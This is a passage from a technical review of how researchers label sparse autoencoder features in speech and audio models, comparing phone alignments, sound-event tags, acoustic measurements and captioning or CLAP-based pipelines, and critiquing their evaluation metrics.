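Two changes would make the test more informative. Shuffling the labels among the features and measuring accuracy again would give the chance level directly. The test could also allow only one answer per frame, for example by adding up the activations of the active features for each label and choosing the label with the largest total.

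Systems that turn speech into discrete codes are easier to score, because a codebook assigns one code to each frame. *GSLM2* (2026) labels each code of the speech model SpidR 2.0 with its dominant phone, as one would label a feature. Nine phones account for half of all codebook usage. Silence is the label for 13% of SpidR 2.0's codes and over 20% of its predecessor's. If a sparse dictionary contains a similar share of silence features, and pauses count as a class, those features will raise the overall accuracy even though they don't identify phones. Reporting accuracy separately for each phone would avoid this problem.

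### Scores for the whole dictionary

Another way to test for phones is to train a classifier on all the features together. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, using dictionaries of 5,120 features with 256 active per frame. The classifier transcribes a recording into phones, and the phone error rate measures how much the transcription differs from the correct sequence, so no alignment is needed. On read speech, the error rate was 6.84% with WavLM's sparse features and 6.08% with its original vectors. The sparse features therefore lose very little phone information, but the error rate doesn't show how many features carry each phone.

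In another experiment relevant to single features, they divided a dictionary's features into two groups and trained one to carry phones and the other to carry the speaker's identity and manner. In one version, for a speech model called SPEAR, a classifier could still identify which of 251 speakers was talking from the phone group alone, with 99.8% accuracy. Adding penalties for leaked information reduced that accuracy to 6.2% but raised the phone error rate from 4.49% to 10.02%.

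A tally of phones can't detect when a feature mixes a phone with voice pitch. A feature that is active on "m" only in low-pitched voices has a purity of 1. The only hint is its modest recall, which could have many other causes. Repeating the tally for each speaker would show that the feature is active on "m" in some voices but not others.

### Parra's study of HuBERT

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) ran TIMIT's hand-labelled training recordings through HuBERT-large and took the output of the last feed-forward layer (1,024 numbers per frame). He trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the resulting 762,438 frames, aiming for about 3% of features to be active at a time, then examined the features whose activation varied most.

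For each of these features, Parra averaged the activation over all frames of each broad class of sound, such as vowels, stops (like "p", "t" and "k") and affricates ("ch" and "j"). Four features were most active on affricates. Others were more active on stops than on vowels, and three were active on every class. Parra concludes that the features are partly monosemantic, which seems fair, but he doesn't report purity or recall for any of them.

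Class averages can mislead when the classes differ greatly in size. Suppose affricates fill 1% of frames and vowels 40%, and a feature's average activation is 2 on affricates and 0.5 on vowels. The averages favour affricates by four to one, but over 100 frames the feature's total activation is 2 on affricates and 20 on vowels, so a randomly chosen active frame is most likely to be a vowel.

Parra also plots when the ten most variable features are active and describes the pattern as spikes, like those of a nerve cell. His plots count a feature as active only above its own 99th percentile, so every feature is active in 1% of frames, regardless of what it responds to. It is more interesting that those frames cluster in time, but almost anything in speech lasts longer than 20 milliseconds and would produce the same clustering.

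The features may reflect spelling as much as sound, because this version of HuBERT had further training to transcribe English into letters and the features come from the last layer before the output. A comparison with the version that never saw transcripts would show how much they reflect spelling.

### Similar phones

Sadov's feature for "ch" and "sh" would fail the majority rule if its active frames were split evenly between the two. Sadov suspects that his dictionary of 200 features was too small to give every sound its own entry, in which case a larger dictionary should separate them. But the model's basic unit may instead be the property that the two sounds share. Choi and colleagues describe the vector for "m" as a sum of directions for voicing, closed lips and nasality. If a sparse autoencoder recovers those directions, it will have one feature for closed lips that is active on "p",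 "b" and "m", and another for voicing that is active on every vowel and most consonants. Neither feature would get a label from a list of phones, although both would be monosemantic relative to a list of articulations.

The labeller can also choose from classes of phones, such as "nasal", "voiced" and "made with the lips". A class always has at least the purity of any phone in it, so the labeller needs F1 or lift to choose between "m" and "nasal". Trying many classes also makes it more likely that one fits by accident, so it is safer to choose the label on half of the clips and measure how well it fits on the other half.

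Some features respond to sequences, such as one that Aparin and colleagues found for the syllable "ba". Since the vowel usually lasts longer than the "b", the majority rule would probably label it a vowel feature, with high purity and low recall. In CosyVoice3, Koriagin and colleagues found a feature for the sequence "ohl" in both text and speech. They named it using Gemini instead of an aligner, so the label could be a sequence. An aligner-based tally can also produce sequence labels if it counts pairs of neighbouring phones.

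### Features for some instances of a vowel

While comparing HuBERT and Whisper features with the brain activity of people listening to audiobooks, Aparin and colleagues noticed that many features were each active mostly on one vowel, but not on all instances of it. Such a feature has high purity but low recall, so a label such as "a" is correct but incomplete.

Neighbouring phones are a natural first explanation. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026) uses forced alignment to divide each phone into classes by the phone before it, or by the phones on both sides. The same classes could label sparse features. With 39 phones, there are 1,521 possible pairs and 59,319 possible triples. A set of 1,000 six-second clips contains 300,000 frames, or about five per triple, so most triples would be too rare to test and pairs are more realistic.

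Stress is another possible explanation for the missing instances. The Carnegie Mellon dictionary marks stress on every vowel, but researchers often strip the marks to leave 39 phones. Keeping them takes no extra work and would show whether a feature responds only to stressed vowels. Speaker, pitch and word are also worth checking, roughly in order of effort. If none of these explains the missing instances, the dictionary may have divided the vowel in a way that no phonetician would. Experiments that remove features one at a time to erase a vowel also suggest that information about the vowel is spread across many features.

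### Word boundaries

Some features do not respond to any phone. Sadov describes one in Whisper tiny that is active at word boundaries, even without a pause. Aparin and colleagues found one feature in layer 11 of HuBERT for the beginning of speech and another for the end. They found them without an aligner, by averaging one-second spectrograms centred on the active frames. The energy lies to the right of the centre for the first feature and to the left for the second.

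A feature that fires at word boundaries looks polysemantic in a tally of phones, because any phone can begin or end a word. The aligner also gives word times, so the labeller can add a "near a word boundary" label to frames within a set distance of a boundary. That distance has to allow for alignment error. In Wagner and Zusag's tests, the Montreal aligner placed about 75% of word endings within 25 milliseconds of the hand-marked time and about 90% within 50 milliseconds, which suggests a tolerance of two frames on each side.

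Such a wide window makes the label common. At three words a second, five frames around each boundary cover 15 of every 50 frames, so the base rate is 30%. A perfect boundary feature would have a lift of only 3.3, whereas a perfect feature for "m", which occurs in 3% of frames, would have a lift of 33.

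## Labelling with sound-event tags and acoustic measurements

Researchers use tagged collections like FSD50K and ESC-50 to label features for sounds that phone alignments don't cover, such as laughter and sirens. They look for features that are active on the clips with a given tag. Labels for properties such as pitch and loudness don't need tags, because software can measure them directly from the recording.

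### AudioSAE's search for tags

Aparin and colleagues used a reference set of 1,000 clips from FSD50K, ESC-50 and three speech collections (LibriTTS, Expresso and ESD). Their search for one tag has three steps:

1. List every feature that is active on clips with the tag.
2. For each of these features, try every threshold from its lowest activation to its highest, in steps of 0.1. At each threshold, predict that the samples above it have the tag, and calculate F1.
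3. Accept the tag as a label for the feature if F1 exceeds 0.5 at any threshold.

The search found features for whispering in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT. The best, in layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6. It also found features for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Features for sighs and sneezes appeared in both models, between layers 1 and 7.

A modest F1 of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the samples above the threshold are whispered and 60% of whispered samples are above it. Or every sample above the threshold could be whispered, with 57% of whispered samples falling below it. The feature would be fairly polysemantic in the first case and monosemantic but incomplete in the second, so reporting purity and recall separately would help.

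The search found no reliable features for animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread these concepts over many features. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026) gives this some support. In a version of CLAP, about eight features on average hold most of the evidence for a label, while speech encoders spread the evidence over broader, more polysemantic sets of features.

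But the F1 rule could also explain both failures. "Animal sounds" is a broad tag, and ESC-50 alone has ten animal classes. If the classes are of equal size, a perfect dog feature has a recall of 0.1 for "animal sounds" and an F1 of 0.18. The models do seem to have narrower animal features, since the same study's captioning method labelled one "birds chirping". For breathing, the problem is that speech recordings often contain audible but untagged breaths. A perfect breath feature would be active on those recordings too, and the search would count each one as an error. Koriagin and colleagues, who didn't use tags, did find breath features in CosyVoice3.

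### Chance matches and shared recording conditions

Aparin and colleagues trained 24 dictionaries for the two models, with 147,456 features in total. Searching every feature at 30 thresholds would require about 4.4 million comparisons for each tag. They don't describe a second set of clips for checking the best matches.

A chance match is much more likely when few clips have the tag. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 clips contain a sneeze, and that a feature unrelated to sneezing ranks the clips at random. If its top two clips both contain sneezes, a threshold just below them gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. The probability of this is about 1 in 50,000, so roughly three of the 147,456 features would pass by luck. With 20 tagged clips, the top seven would all need to have the tag, which is practically impossible by chance. Aparin and colleagues don't say how many clips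 each tag had.

Common tags have the opposite problem. At the lowest threshold, the search can predict the tag for every clip. If a share p of the clips has the tag, this gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which exceeds 0.5 whenever p is above one third. Almost any feature would pass for a tag like "speech" in a set that is mostly speech.

Diwan and colleagues avoid both problems in their search for 21 human tags and 55 measured properties in text-to-speech models. They divide the speakers into three groups, using 70% to choose features and train a classifier, 10% to set the threshold and 20% to calculate F1. They then subtract the F1 of a classifier that always predicts the tag:

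normalised F1 = (F1 − F1_always) / (1 − F1_always)

If half of the recordings have a tag, always predicting it scores an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.8 becomes 0.4 after adjusting for that baseline. In all six models tested, two sparse features were enough to predict whispering well. This makes it more plausible that the whispering features in HuBERT are real, although the models are different.

If most of the whispering in a dataset comes from one collection, a feature that responds to that collection's microphone will look like a whispering feature, even on held-out clips. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, reduce this risk by generating recordings in which the same voice speaks the same sentence, once neutrally and once with an emotion. They score each feature by the share of emotional sentences on which it is active,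 minus the share of neutral ones. The top six features for anger all scored 1, so they were active in every angry sentence and in no neutral one. Because their text-to-speech model copies each emotion from a reference recording, a feature could still be responding to something else that the angry references share.

### Sound source or acoustic property

Sadov found several features in Whisper that each respond to a mixture of ESC-50 sounds:

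| Feature | Sounds |
|---|---|
| 5713 | Sirens, animal cries and infant cries |
| 1750 | Animal bleating, human laughter and bird calls |
| 2641 | Coughing, laughter and sneezing |
| 17967 | Bells, buzzing and honking |

The tag search would handle these features badly. Suppose a feature is active on every clip of three equally common classes and on nothing else. For any one of the three tags, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no label. With two classes, F1 rises to 0.67 and the feature passes for both tags. Someone who searched for only one of them would give the feature a label that describes only half the clips on which it is active.

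Feature 5713 may respond to a wail with a sliding pitch, and the other three features may also each respond to an acoustic property that has no tag. For example, a bleat, a laugh and many bird calls all pulse several times a second. Coughs, laughs and sneezes are all bursts of air from a person's mouth or nose, so feature 2641 may even have a single source if the source is described more broadly.

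A shared property is easy to invent after seeing the list, so it needs a test on new sounds. Feature 5713 could be tested on a two-tone siren, which jumps between notes instead of sliding, and on a slide whistle, which slides in pitch but is not a siren. If the feature follows sliding pitch, it should be active on the whistle and not on the siren. A synthesiser could then vary the speed, height and loudness of the slide one at a time. Sadov reports no test of this kind. A third possibility is that Whisper groups these sounds because they resemble voices but contain nothing to transcribe, in which case neither the source nor a simple acoustic property would predict the feature's activity well.

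One result from AudioSAE is consistent with the idea that many features follow acoustic properties. Aparin and colleagues looked for features that specialised in speech, music or everyday sounds, and also compared these domains in pairs, so a feature could specialise in two of them. In most layers of both models, almost all the features that specialised in everyday sounds also specialised in music. A feature for a sustained tone would do this, since both bells and violins produce one. But a music collection is also varied enough to contain many everyday sounds, which could also explain the overlap.

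In a model that generates sound, researchers can also increase a feature's activation and measure how the output changes. Du and colleagues did this with a feature they had selected for emotion. Average pitch rose by 23 Hz and loudness also rose, but duration did not change significantly. In a further test on 20 neutral sentences, the brightness of the sound rose and fell with the feature's activation. Both "emotion" and "higher, louder and brighter" are therefore reasonable labels for such a feature, though the second is more specific. Koriagin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the laughter feature in CosyVoice3. They raised the probability of laughter in the output, as judged by a separate detector, from 0.015 to 0.791, which supports the tag.

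A failed intervention is weaker evidence against a label. In Qwen3-TTS, Diwan and colleagues predicted a recording's duration well from two features at layer 19, but increasing those features barely changed the duration. Across all 55 measured properties, how well two features predicted a property was only weakly correlated with how much they changed it (0.20 to 0.22).

### Averaged spectrograms

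Aparin and colleagues found the HuBERT features for the start and end of speech by averaging mel spectrograms of one-second windows from the clips with each feature's highest activations. Mel spectrograms use narrow frequency bands at low pitches and wide ones at high pitches, roughly like human hearing. Anything that occurs at the same time and frequency in most windows stays visible in the average, and the rest blurs.

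They were looking for features that mark the edges of words, and had predicted that the energy would lie on one side of the centre for beginnings and on the other for ends. Both patterns appeared among the five features whose activity differed most between speech and other recordings. Similar features appeared in several layers of HuBERT and Whisper. Predicting the patterns beforehand makes the result more convincing, because an averaged picture is easy to over-interpret. The lopsided shape is also evidence, because windows centred on random moments of speech would have about as much energy on the left as on the right.

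Averaging spectrograms works less well when the pattern appears at different frequencies in different windows. If a feature responds to rising pitch, one window might contain a rise from 200 to 300 Hz and another a rise from 500 to 750 Hz. Over hundreds of windows, the rises would blur together, leaving no visible slope. If feature 5713 follows sliding pitch, averaging would probably hide this. A feature with two unrelated triggers would produce an average that resembles neither. Aligning the windows by pitch would help with the first problem, and grouping similar windows before averaging would help with the second.

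### Pitch, loudness and timbre

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the picture with numbers. The dictionaries come from three systems that compress sound: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the autoencoder used by the music generator DiffRhythm. The researchers used about 31 hours of chorales, singing, drums, guitar and piano, and measured three properties over time. They divided each property into classes and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the sparse features:

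p = softmax(Wf + b)

Here f holds all the feature activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Feature j contributes W_kj × f_j to the score for class k, so a feature with a large weight for the note C5 is a candidate for the label "C5".

| Property | Measurement | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | CREPE, a pitch tracker | 66, one per semitone | 0.75–0.87 |
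| Loudness | Energy in short windows | 20 | 0.56–0.63 for EnCodec, 0.17–0.49 for the others |
| Timbre | Spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy | 20 | 0.17–0.46 |

Random guessing would score about 0.015 for pitch and 0.05 for the other two. Always choosing the most common class would be a stricter baseline, but the paper doesn't report that score. Accuracy also counts near misses as errors, so many of the errors behind the low timbre scores may be only one class off.

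The pitch measurements are questionable for some of the music. CREPE estimates one pitch at a time, but a quarter of the recordings are of drums, which mostly have no clear pitch. Another third are four-part chorales, which have several pitches at once unless the parts are analysed separately. Diwan and colleagues handle this better by leaving out recordings where a measurement is unreliable, for example because too few frames are voiced.

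Loudness can be easier to recover than pitch. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) predicted 88 acoustic measurements from the ordinary vectors of models used for animal sounds, without a sparse autoencoder. Loudness was the easiest to predict, with 76% of its variance explained, and pitch was the hardest, with 33%.

The more serious limitation for labelling, as with the phone classifiers, is that the score is for the whole dictionary rather than for single features. The original vectors might also do just as well. Diwan and colleagues made this comparison for speech. When the classifier could use every feature, sparse features predicted the measured properties less well than random directions did. When it could use only two, which is much closer to testing a single feature's label, sparse features in Qwen3-TTS did better than the alternatives on average.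 Two features predicted pitch, loudness and the speaker's gender well, among other properties, but speaking rate and many properties of the spectrum needed far more.

The researchers also changed sounds by adding a multiple of one row of W to the features. In a chorale passage, this moved the pitch towards C5 and left loudness and timbre largely unchanged. The row has a weight for each of the dictionary's 16,384 features, so the edit shows that the dictionary has a direction for C5, but not that it has a single feature for C5.

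### Language and hold music in TitaNet

In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) studied TitaNet, a speaker-recognition model that turns a whole recording into a single vector of 192 numbers, so there are no frames to label. They trained dictionaries on about 1.1 million vectors from customer-support calls, each covering four to eight seconds. They first tried to name the features by listening, but most matched nothing obvious in the audio. They then tagged recordings by language and by whether they contained hold music, used a classifier to pick the most useful feature for each tag, and tested that feature alone on withheld recordings.

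In a dictionary of 200 features with 20 active at a time, the best feature for Spanish had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 95.5%. The best feature for music had a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 99.1%. These scores are much higher than an F1 of 0.6, but the tests were easier. Each had only two classes of equal size, Spanish against English and music against voices. The music figures imply that about 8% of voice recordings activated the music feature. At that rate, if only 2% of recordings were music, precision would fall to about 20%. The music test also included no recordings of plain noise, so the feature might mean "no voice" instead of "music".

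The Spanish feature's errors also suggest a different label. Pluth and colleagues report that 91% of the English recordings that wrongly activated it seemed to come from native Spanish speakers. (The test set can have had only about three such errors, so this percentage must come from a larger set of recordings.) The feature may follow an accent or way of speaking that usually accompanies Spanish. Testing it on Spanish spoken with an English accent would help show whether it responds to the accent or the language.

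In larger dictionaries, the best Spanish feature had a recall of only about 70%, because the feature had split into one for women and one for men, and women made up 70% of the Spanish test recordings. As with a dictionary that splits "m" among several features, the low recall doesn't make either feature polysemantic. No dictionary had a feature for English, the language of most of the calls. Pluth and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder treats English as the default. A tag search can't find a feature for something the dictionary represents by leaving features inactive.

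## Labelling with captioning models and audio-text embeddings

Phone alignments, tags and acoustic measurements all require someone to decide in advance what a feature might respond to. A captioning model, which describes a recording in a sentence, needs no list of candidates. If a feature responds to creaking doors, the captions of its top clips may mention them even if nobody thought to look for them. But the label can contain only what the captions mention. CLAP, an audio-text embedding model, can compare a recording with any phrase directly, without captions. Several studies also use it to evaluate labels from other models.

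### Four pipelines

| Study | Input | Model that describes the sound | Model that writes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Every clip in the probing set | SALMONN | Llama-2-chat-13B |
| Singh and colleagues | Ten clips joined end to end | Gemini Flash 1.5, or Essentia's classifiers | The same model |
| Aparin and colleagues | Two-second chunks of active frames | A compact captioning model from 2024 | GPT-4o mini |
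| Faisal and colleagues | Four whole clips | SeaLLM-Audio-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |

Wu and colleagues first caption every clip in the probing set with SALMONN, an open model for speech, music and other sounds. The text-only model Llama-2 then summarises what the captions of the clips that activate each neuron most strongly have in common, and does the same for the clips that activate it most weakly. The points found only in the first summary form the neuron's description. The researchers then extract single words, such as adjectives, from the description and use Llama-2 to keep only those that describe a sound, such as "high-pitched" but not "running".

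AR&D uses a simpler method: SeaLLM-Audio writes a detailed caption for each of the four top clips, and Llama-3 receives the captions with the instruction to "Describe the common sound-related concept present among these captions". Llama-3 gets no captions of other clips for comparison, so it can't identify which shared details are distinctive. If all four clips come from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, the captions will share "a person speaking" whether the feature responds to anger, to a certain actor or to the recording studio.

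Aparin and colleagues captioned two-second chunks of audio and used GPT-4o mini to merge the captions into one label. This gave them names for sounds that their datasets had no tags for, such as "ringing alarms" and "high-pitched beeping".

Of the four, only Singh and colleagues use a single model to both process the audio and write the label. They give Gemini the top ten clips, about 100 seconds of music in total, and it returns tags with confidence scores, an overall label and a description. As an alternative, they tag the same clips with classifiers from Essentia, a music-analysis library. These classifiers can only choose tags from fixed vocabularies, so Gemini should have the greatest advantage on features that those vocabularies don't cover. However, the researchers named their most unusual examples by hand, including "single instrument, single note" and "electronic beeps and boops",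 so these examples don't show whether Gemini could have produced the names.

### A test with known labels

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a neuron's label from a list, here the 50 classes of ESC-50. They used a classifier's output neurons for the test because training ties each one to a known class, whereas nobody knows the true label of a hidden neuron or a sparse feature.

The first method labels a neuron by comparing its activations with captions of the clips. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name and each caption into a vector. The similarity between a class name, such as "dog", and a clip's caption is that clip's score for the class. The method chooses whichever of the 50 classes has scores that best match the neuron's activations across clips. It uses every clip in the probing set, whereas the other three pipelines use only the strongest examples.

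The second method is the same except that CLAP compares the class name with the recording itself, so it needs no captions. In the third, Llama-2 uses the neuron's description to pick a class from the list.

The three test models were AST and two versions of BEATs, one with all its layers fine-tuned on ESC-50 and one with only its last layer trained on that dataset. All figures are percentages.

| | AST | BEATs, fully fine-tuned | BEATs, last layer only |
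|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own accuracy on ESC-50 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, matching through captions | 100 | 76 | 58 |
| Correct labels, matching through CLAP | 96 | 74 | 46 |
| Correct labels, Llama-2 choosing from the description | 72 | 52 | 16 |

Captions beat CLAP on all three models, but the advantage is modest. Each model has only 50 output neurons, so one neuron equals two percentage points, and captions led by two, one and six neurons. In total, captions gave the right label for 117 of 150 neurons and CLAP for 108. Wu and colleagues also tried five formulas for comparing similarities with activations and reported the best one for each method. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so the best formula for them can't be chosen this way.

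The labels get much worse from left to right. Wu and colleagues attribute this to misclassified clips, which give some output neurons misleading activations. But from the first model to the last, the models' accuracy falls by only ten points while the caption method's falls by 42, so misclassification seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. For the last model, the correct class was among the five best matches for 82% of neurons, so some of the errors may be confusions between similar classes.

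The last row matters most for the later pipelines because AudioSAE and AR&D both use the approach that did worst here, in which a language model finds what a few captions have in common. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters is weak by 2026 standards, and a newer model would probably do better. But neither study repeated the test with its own captioning and language models, although the test needs only a classifier and a tagged dataset.

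The ranking was different for hidden neurons. Wu and colleagues removed all the hidden neurons labelled with a given class and measured how much the model's output scores fell. If the labels are right, the score for that class should fall more than the others. In AST, removing neurons whose descriptions named the class lowered its score by 10.7 on average and the scores of other classes by 6.8. With labels from the caption-matching method, which had been perfect on AST's output neurons, the drops were 7.2 and 7.4, so those labels were no better than random at finding neurons that matter for a class.

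One likely reason is that the matching method in this experiment gave every neuron its three best classes, even if the neuron responded to none of the 50. A description, by contrast, names a class only if the captions mention it. Sparse features are closer to hidden neurons than to output neurons, in that they may not respond to any of the given classes, so perfect labelling accuracy on an output layer is only weak evidence of accuracy on sparse features.

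### Naming features with CLAP alone

When a dictionary is trained on the vectors of an audio-text model, its feature directions lie in the same space as the vectors for phrases, so a labeller can compare a feature with "jazzy" or "violin" without playing any recording. Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, tested this on dictionaries of 4,096 features for CLAP and MuQ, using one vector for each ten-second snippet of music.

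For each of 20 common tags, they took the features whose directions were closest to the tag's text vector and checked whether recordings with the tag activated them. Often none of these features were active. A small classifier given only these features detected the tag at about chance level, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a recording with the tag above one without it) of about 0.5.

Guinot and colleagues attribute this to the gap between text and audio vectors. Training pulls a recording's vector towards that of its description, but the two kinds still occupy different regions of the space. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first coordinate stands for guitar, the second for distortion, and the third is positive for recordings and negative for texts. A guitar recording is at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the word "guitar" at (0.8, 0, −0.6).

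| Feature direction | Similarity to the word "guitar" | Similarity to a guitar recording |
|---|---|---|
| A: (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| B: (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | 0.77 | 0.19 |

Feature A is the one that guitar recordings activate, but the comparison with text gives the name to feature B.

Guinot and colleagues' remedy is to look for a set of features that reproduces the phrase's vector together. If t is the vector of the phrase, D the decoder and z a sparse set of activations, they choose z to minimise

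1 − cos(t, Dz) + γ · Γ(Dz)

where Γ measures how far Dz is from the vectors of real recordings, and γ sets how much that distance counts. The second term discourages solutions like feature B, which match the text but resemble no recording. With the features chosen this way, the classifier's AUROC rose to between about 0.65 and 0.80. The method finds features for a given phrase, though, and a labeller usually needs the reverse, a phrase for a given feature.

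Whisper and HuBERT have no text vectors in the same space as their features, so the labeller can't use this shortcut and has to compare the feature's activity with CLAP's similarities over many recordings, as in AND. The gap probably affects this comparison less. If all texts are displaced in the same direction, a phrase's similarity to every recording changes by roughly the same amount, and the order of the recordings stays the same. That may be why CLAP labelled 96% of AST's output neurons correctly but did no better than chance in Guinot and colleagues' test, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

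### Why a "ba" feature became "a man is speaking"

Aparin and colleagues' pipeline labelled their feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", which is true but too general to identify the syllable.

They blame the captioning model, whose training data was mostly music and everyday sounds. A model trained to describe scenes is unlikely to mention a syllable. GPT-4o mini merges the captions without access to the audio, so if ten captions all mention only a man speaking, it can't recover the syllable "ba".

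They add a second explanation for another feature, which responds to the vowel "A". Its chunks consist of many people each producing the same vowel. Because there are no words around the vowel, the captioning model may describe the chunk as a conversation among several speakers. The same could apply to "ba", although its label mentions only one man, which suggests that the captioning model didn't detect several speakers.

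If the training data is at fault, the pipeline needs a captioning model trained on phonetics, but if the splicing is at fault, playing each "ba" within its original word would be enough. Captioning the same feature from spliced and unspliced clips would distinguish the two explanations, but Aparin and colleagues report no such comparison.

Merging can also lose details that the captions do contain. Suppose a feature responds to whispering, and the captions of three chunks are "a woman whispers", "a man speaks quietly" and "someone is talking in a room". A model asked what all three share could reasonably answer "a person speaking". If asked how they differ from captions of other speech clips, it would be more likely to answer "quiet" or "whispered". Of the four pipelines, only AND makes such a comparison while writing the label.

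### CLAP as a judge

Checking thousands of labels by ear is slow, so Faisal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both score labels with CLAP.

AR&D uses CLAP both to help choose the 5,000 features and to grade their names. A weakness in CLAP can therefore affect both steps, and the grading won't reveal mistakes made in the selection.

The top clips for a feature that detects the phone "p" all contain speech, so CLAP probably places them close together and the feature is kept. The captions mention people talking, so the feature is named "speech", which matches a reference concept. The evaluation then counts a useless label as a success. Another feature might follow rising pitch, whether in a siren, a violin or a question. CLAP would probably place these clips far apart, so the feature would be removed before naming. Its removal wouldn't lower precision, which is calculated only from the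 names that remain.

The circularity can't explain the whole result, because names based on random clips did far worse in the same CLAP-based evaluation. So the names depend on the clips that activate each feature. But AR&D's F1 of 0.60 may not reflect the accuracy of names across the whole dictionary, including the features that CLAP helped to exclude.

Singh and colleagues use CLAP to measure how well a label matches a feature's top clips. Essentia's tags scored higher than Gemini's labels overall, though the scores overlapped considerably. CLAP may favour Essentia because CLAP's developers built part of its training text from keyword tags, which resemble Essentia's labels more than Gemini's freer descriptions. But listeners were also more confident in Essentia's tags, so the ranking may well be right.

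The comparison of Gemini models is harder to believe. Singh and colleagues ran their pipeline with Flash 1.5, Flash 2.0, Flash 2.5 and Pro 2.5, and the oldest model, Flash 1.5, got the highest CLAP scores. They call this surprising and acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a judge, but they still used these scores to choose Flash 1.5 for their main results.

Flash 1.5 might be better at describing music, but there are other possible explanations. Newer models may write longer and more specific labels. "Detuned upright piano with tape hiss" could be a better label than "piano" and still get a lower score if CLAP has seen few texts like it. The number of tags may also matter, since one comparison uses each feature's highest-scoring label. If both models' tags were equally good, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the best of five tags would average 0.42 and the best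 of ten 0.45.

The comparison would be more convincing if every model had to return the same number of tags in the same format. A better test would be to have each model label the output neurons of a music classifier, where the correct answers are known and CLAP isn't needed to evaluate the labels. This comparison is the only one in these studies that tests captioning models on the same features, and it isn't enough to decide which model to use.

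### What audio models could describe by late 2026

The captioning models in the four pipelines date from 2025 or earlier. Later models transcribe phones much better. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni with specialist phone recognisers. They measured errors in articulatory properties, such as voicing, so that confusing "p" with "b" counts as a smaller error than confusing "p" with "a". On three collections of English speech, Gemini averaged 13.7% and Qwen3-Omni 12.0%, while the best specialists reached 10.6%. On languages that the specialists had not been trained on, the best specialist averaged 18.7%, Gemini 53.8% and Qwen3-Omni 105.4%. (A rate above 100% is possible because a model can add sounds that nobody said.)

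By October 2026, a newer Gemini had caught up on English. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-Audio-1.5 on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English sentences read by non-native speakers. The phone error rate in the table is the usual measure, which counts every wrong phone equally. The third column gives the share of mispronounced phones that a model transcribed as if the speaker had said them correctly. F1 gives credit only if the model detects the error and identifies the phone the speaker said. All figures are percentages.

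| Transcriber | Phone error rate | Mispronunciations missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 20.5 | 72.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 22.3 | 64.7 | 26.4 |
| ZIPA-CTC-NS, a specialist recogniser | 22.0 | 74.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned on TIMIT | 28.5 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Trained human annotators (100 sentences) | 18.3 | 49.2 | 42.3 |

Gemini has the lowest error rate of the models tested on these recordings, close to the rate at which trained people disagree with the original transcripts. But it misses almost three quarters of the mispronunciations, probably because it recognises the word and writes the phones the word should contain. The fine-tuned Qwen model makes more errors overall but finds far more of the mispronunciations. People also missed about half of the mispronunciations marked in the original transcripts, so part of the problem is that accented phones are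 often ambiguous.

*SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark for Levantine Arabic, reports a similar result. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 20.5% of characters wrong when it transcribed the sounds directly, and 18.9% when it first wrote ordinary Arabic text and then converted that text to phonetic symbols. GPT-Audio also did slightly better when it wrote the text first.

A labelling model that relies on words has the same weakness as a forced aligner with a standard dictionary. The model should work well for a feature that responds to "th" in careful speech. But if a speaker says "dis" for "this" and a "d" feature responds, the model may output "th", and the clip will look like an exception to the correct label, "d".

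Pitch and loudness are a more serious problem. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if one property of a short speech recording, such as pitch, loudness, background noise or echo, increased or decreased over time. The changes were either gradual or sudden. People were correct 94.4% of the time. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, was correct 51.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing the speech with plain tones helped a little, but no model exceeded 65% for any property.

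Some of these models represented the change internally. For loudness and noise, Ryu and Yanaka found that a linear classifier could read the direction of change from the final layers, although the model's written answer was no better than chance. *RAIL* (2026) describes a similar divide across a wider set of tasks, with 18 of 26 models performing better on listening tasks where knowledge of language helps than on phonetic coding, absolute pitch and rhythm.

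Faisal and colleagues give rising pitch as an example of what a monosemantic feature might capture, but these models fail to describe it. A pipeline that uses them for labelling would probably name the sound source instead. It would be safer to measure pitch and loudness with ordinary software and give the numbers to the language model along with the captions. Phones from a forced aligner could be supplied in the same way, so that the language model would have to find the common element but not detect it in the audio.

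### Labels from Gemini 3.0 Pro

Koriagin and colleagues built the newest of these labelling pipelines for CosyVoice3 in June 2026. Gemini 3.0 Pro processes the audio clips directly, so the pipeline has no separate captioning step. For features that respond to speech, the prompt specifies that the label should describe an acoustic, phonetic or prosodic property, and it includes clips from unrelated features for contrast.

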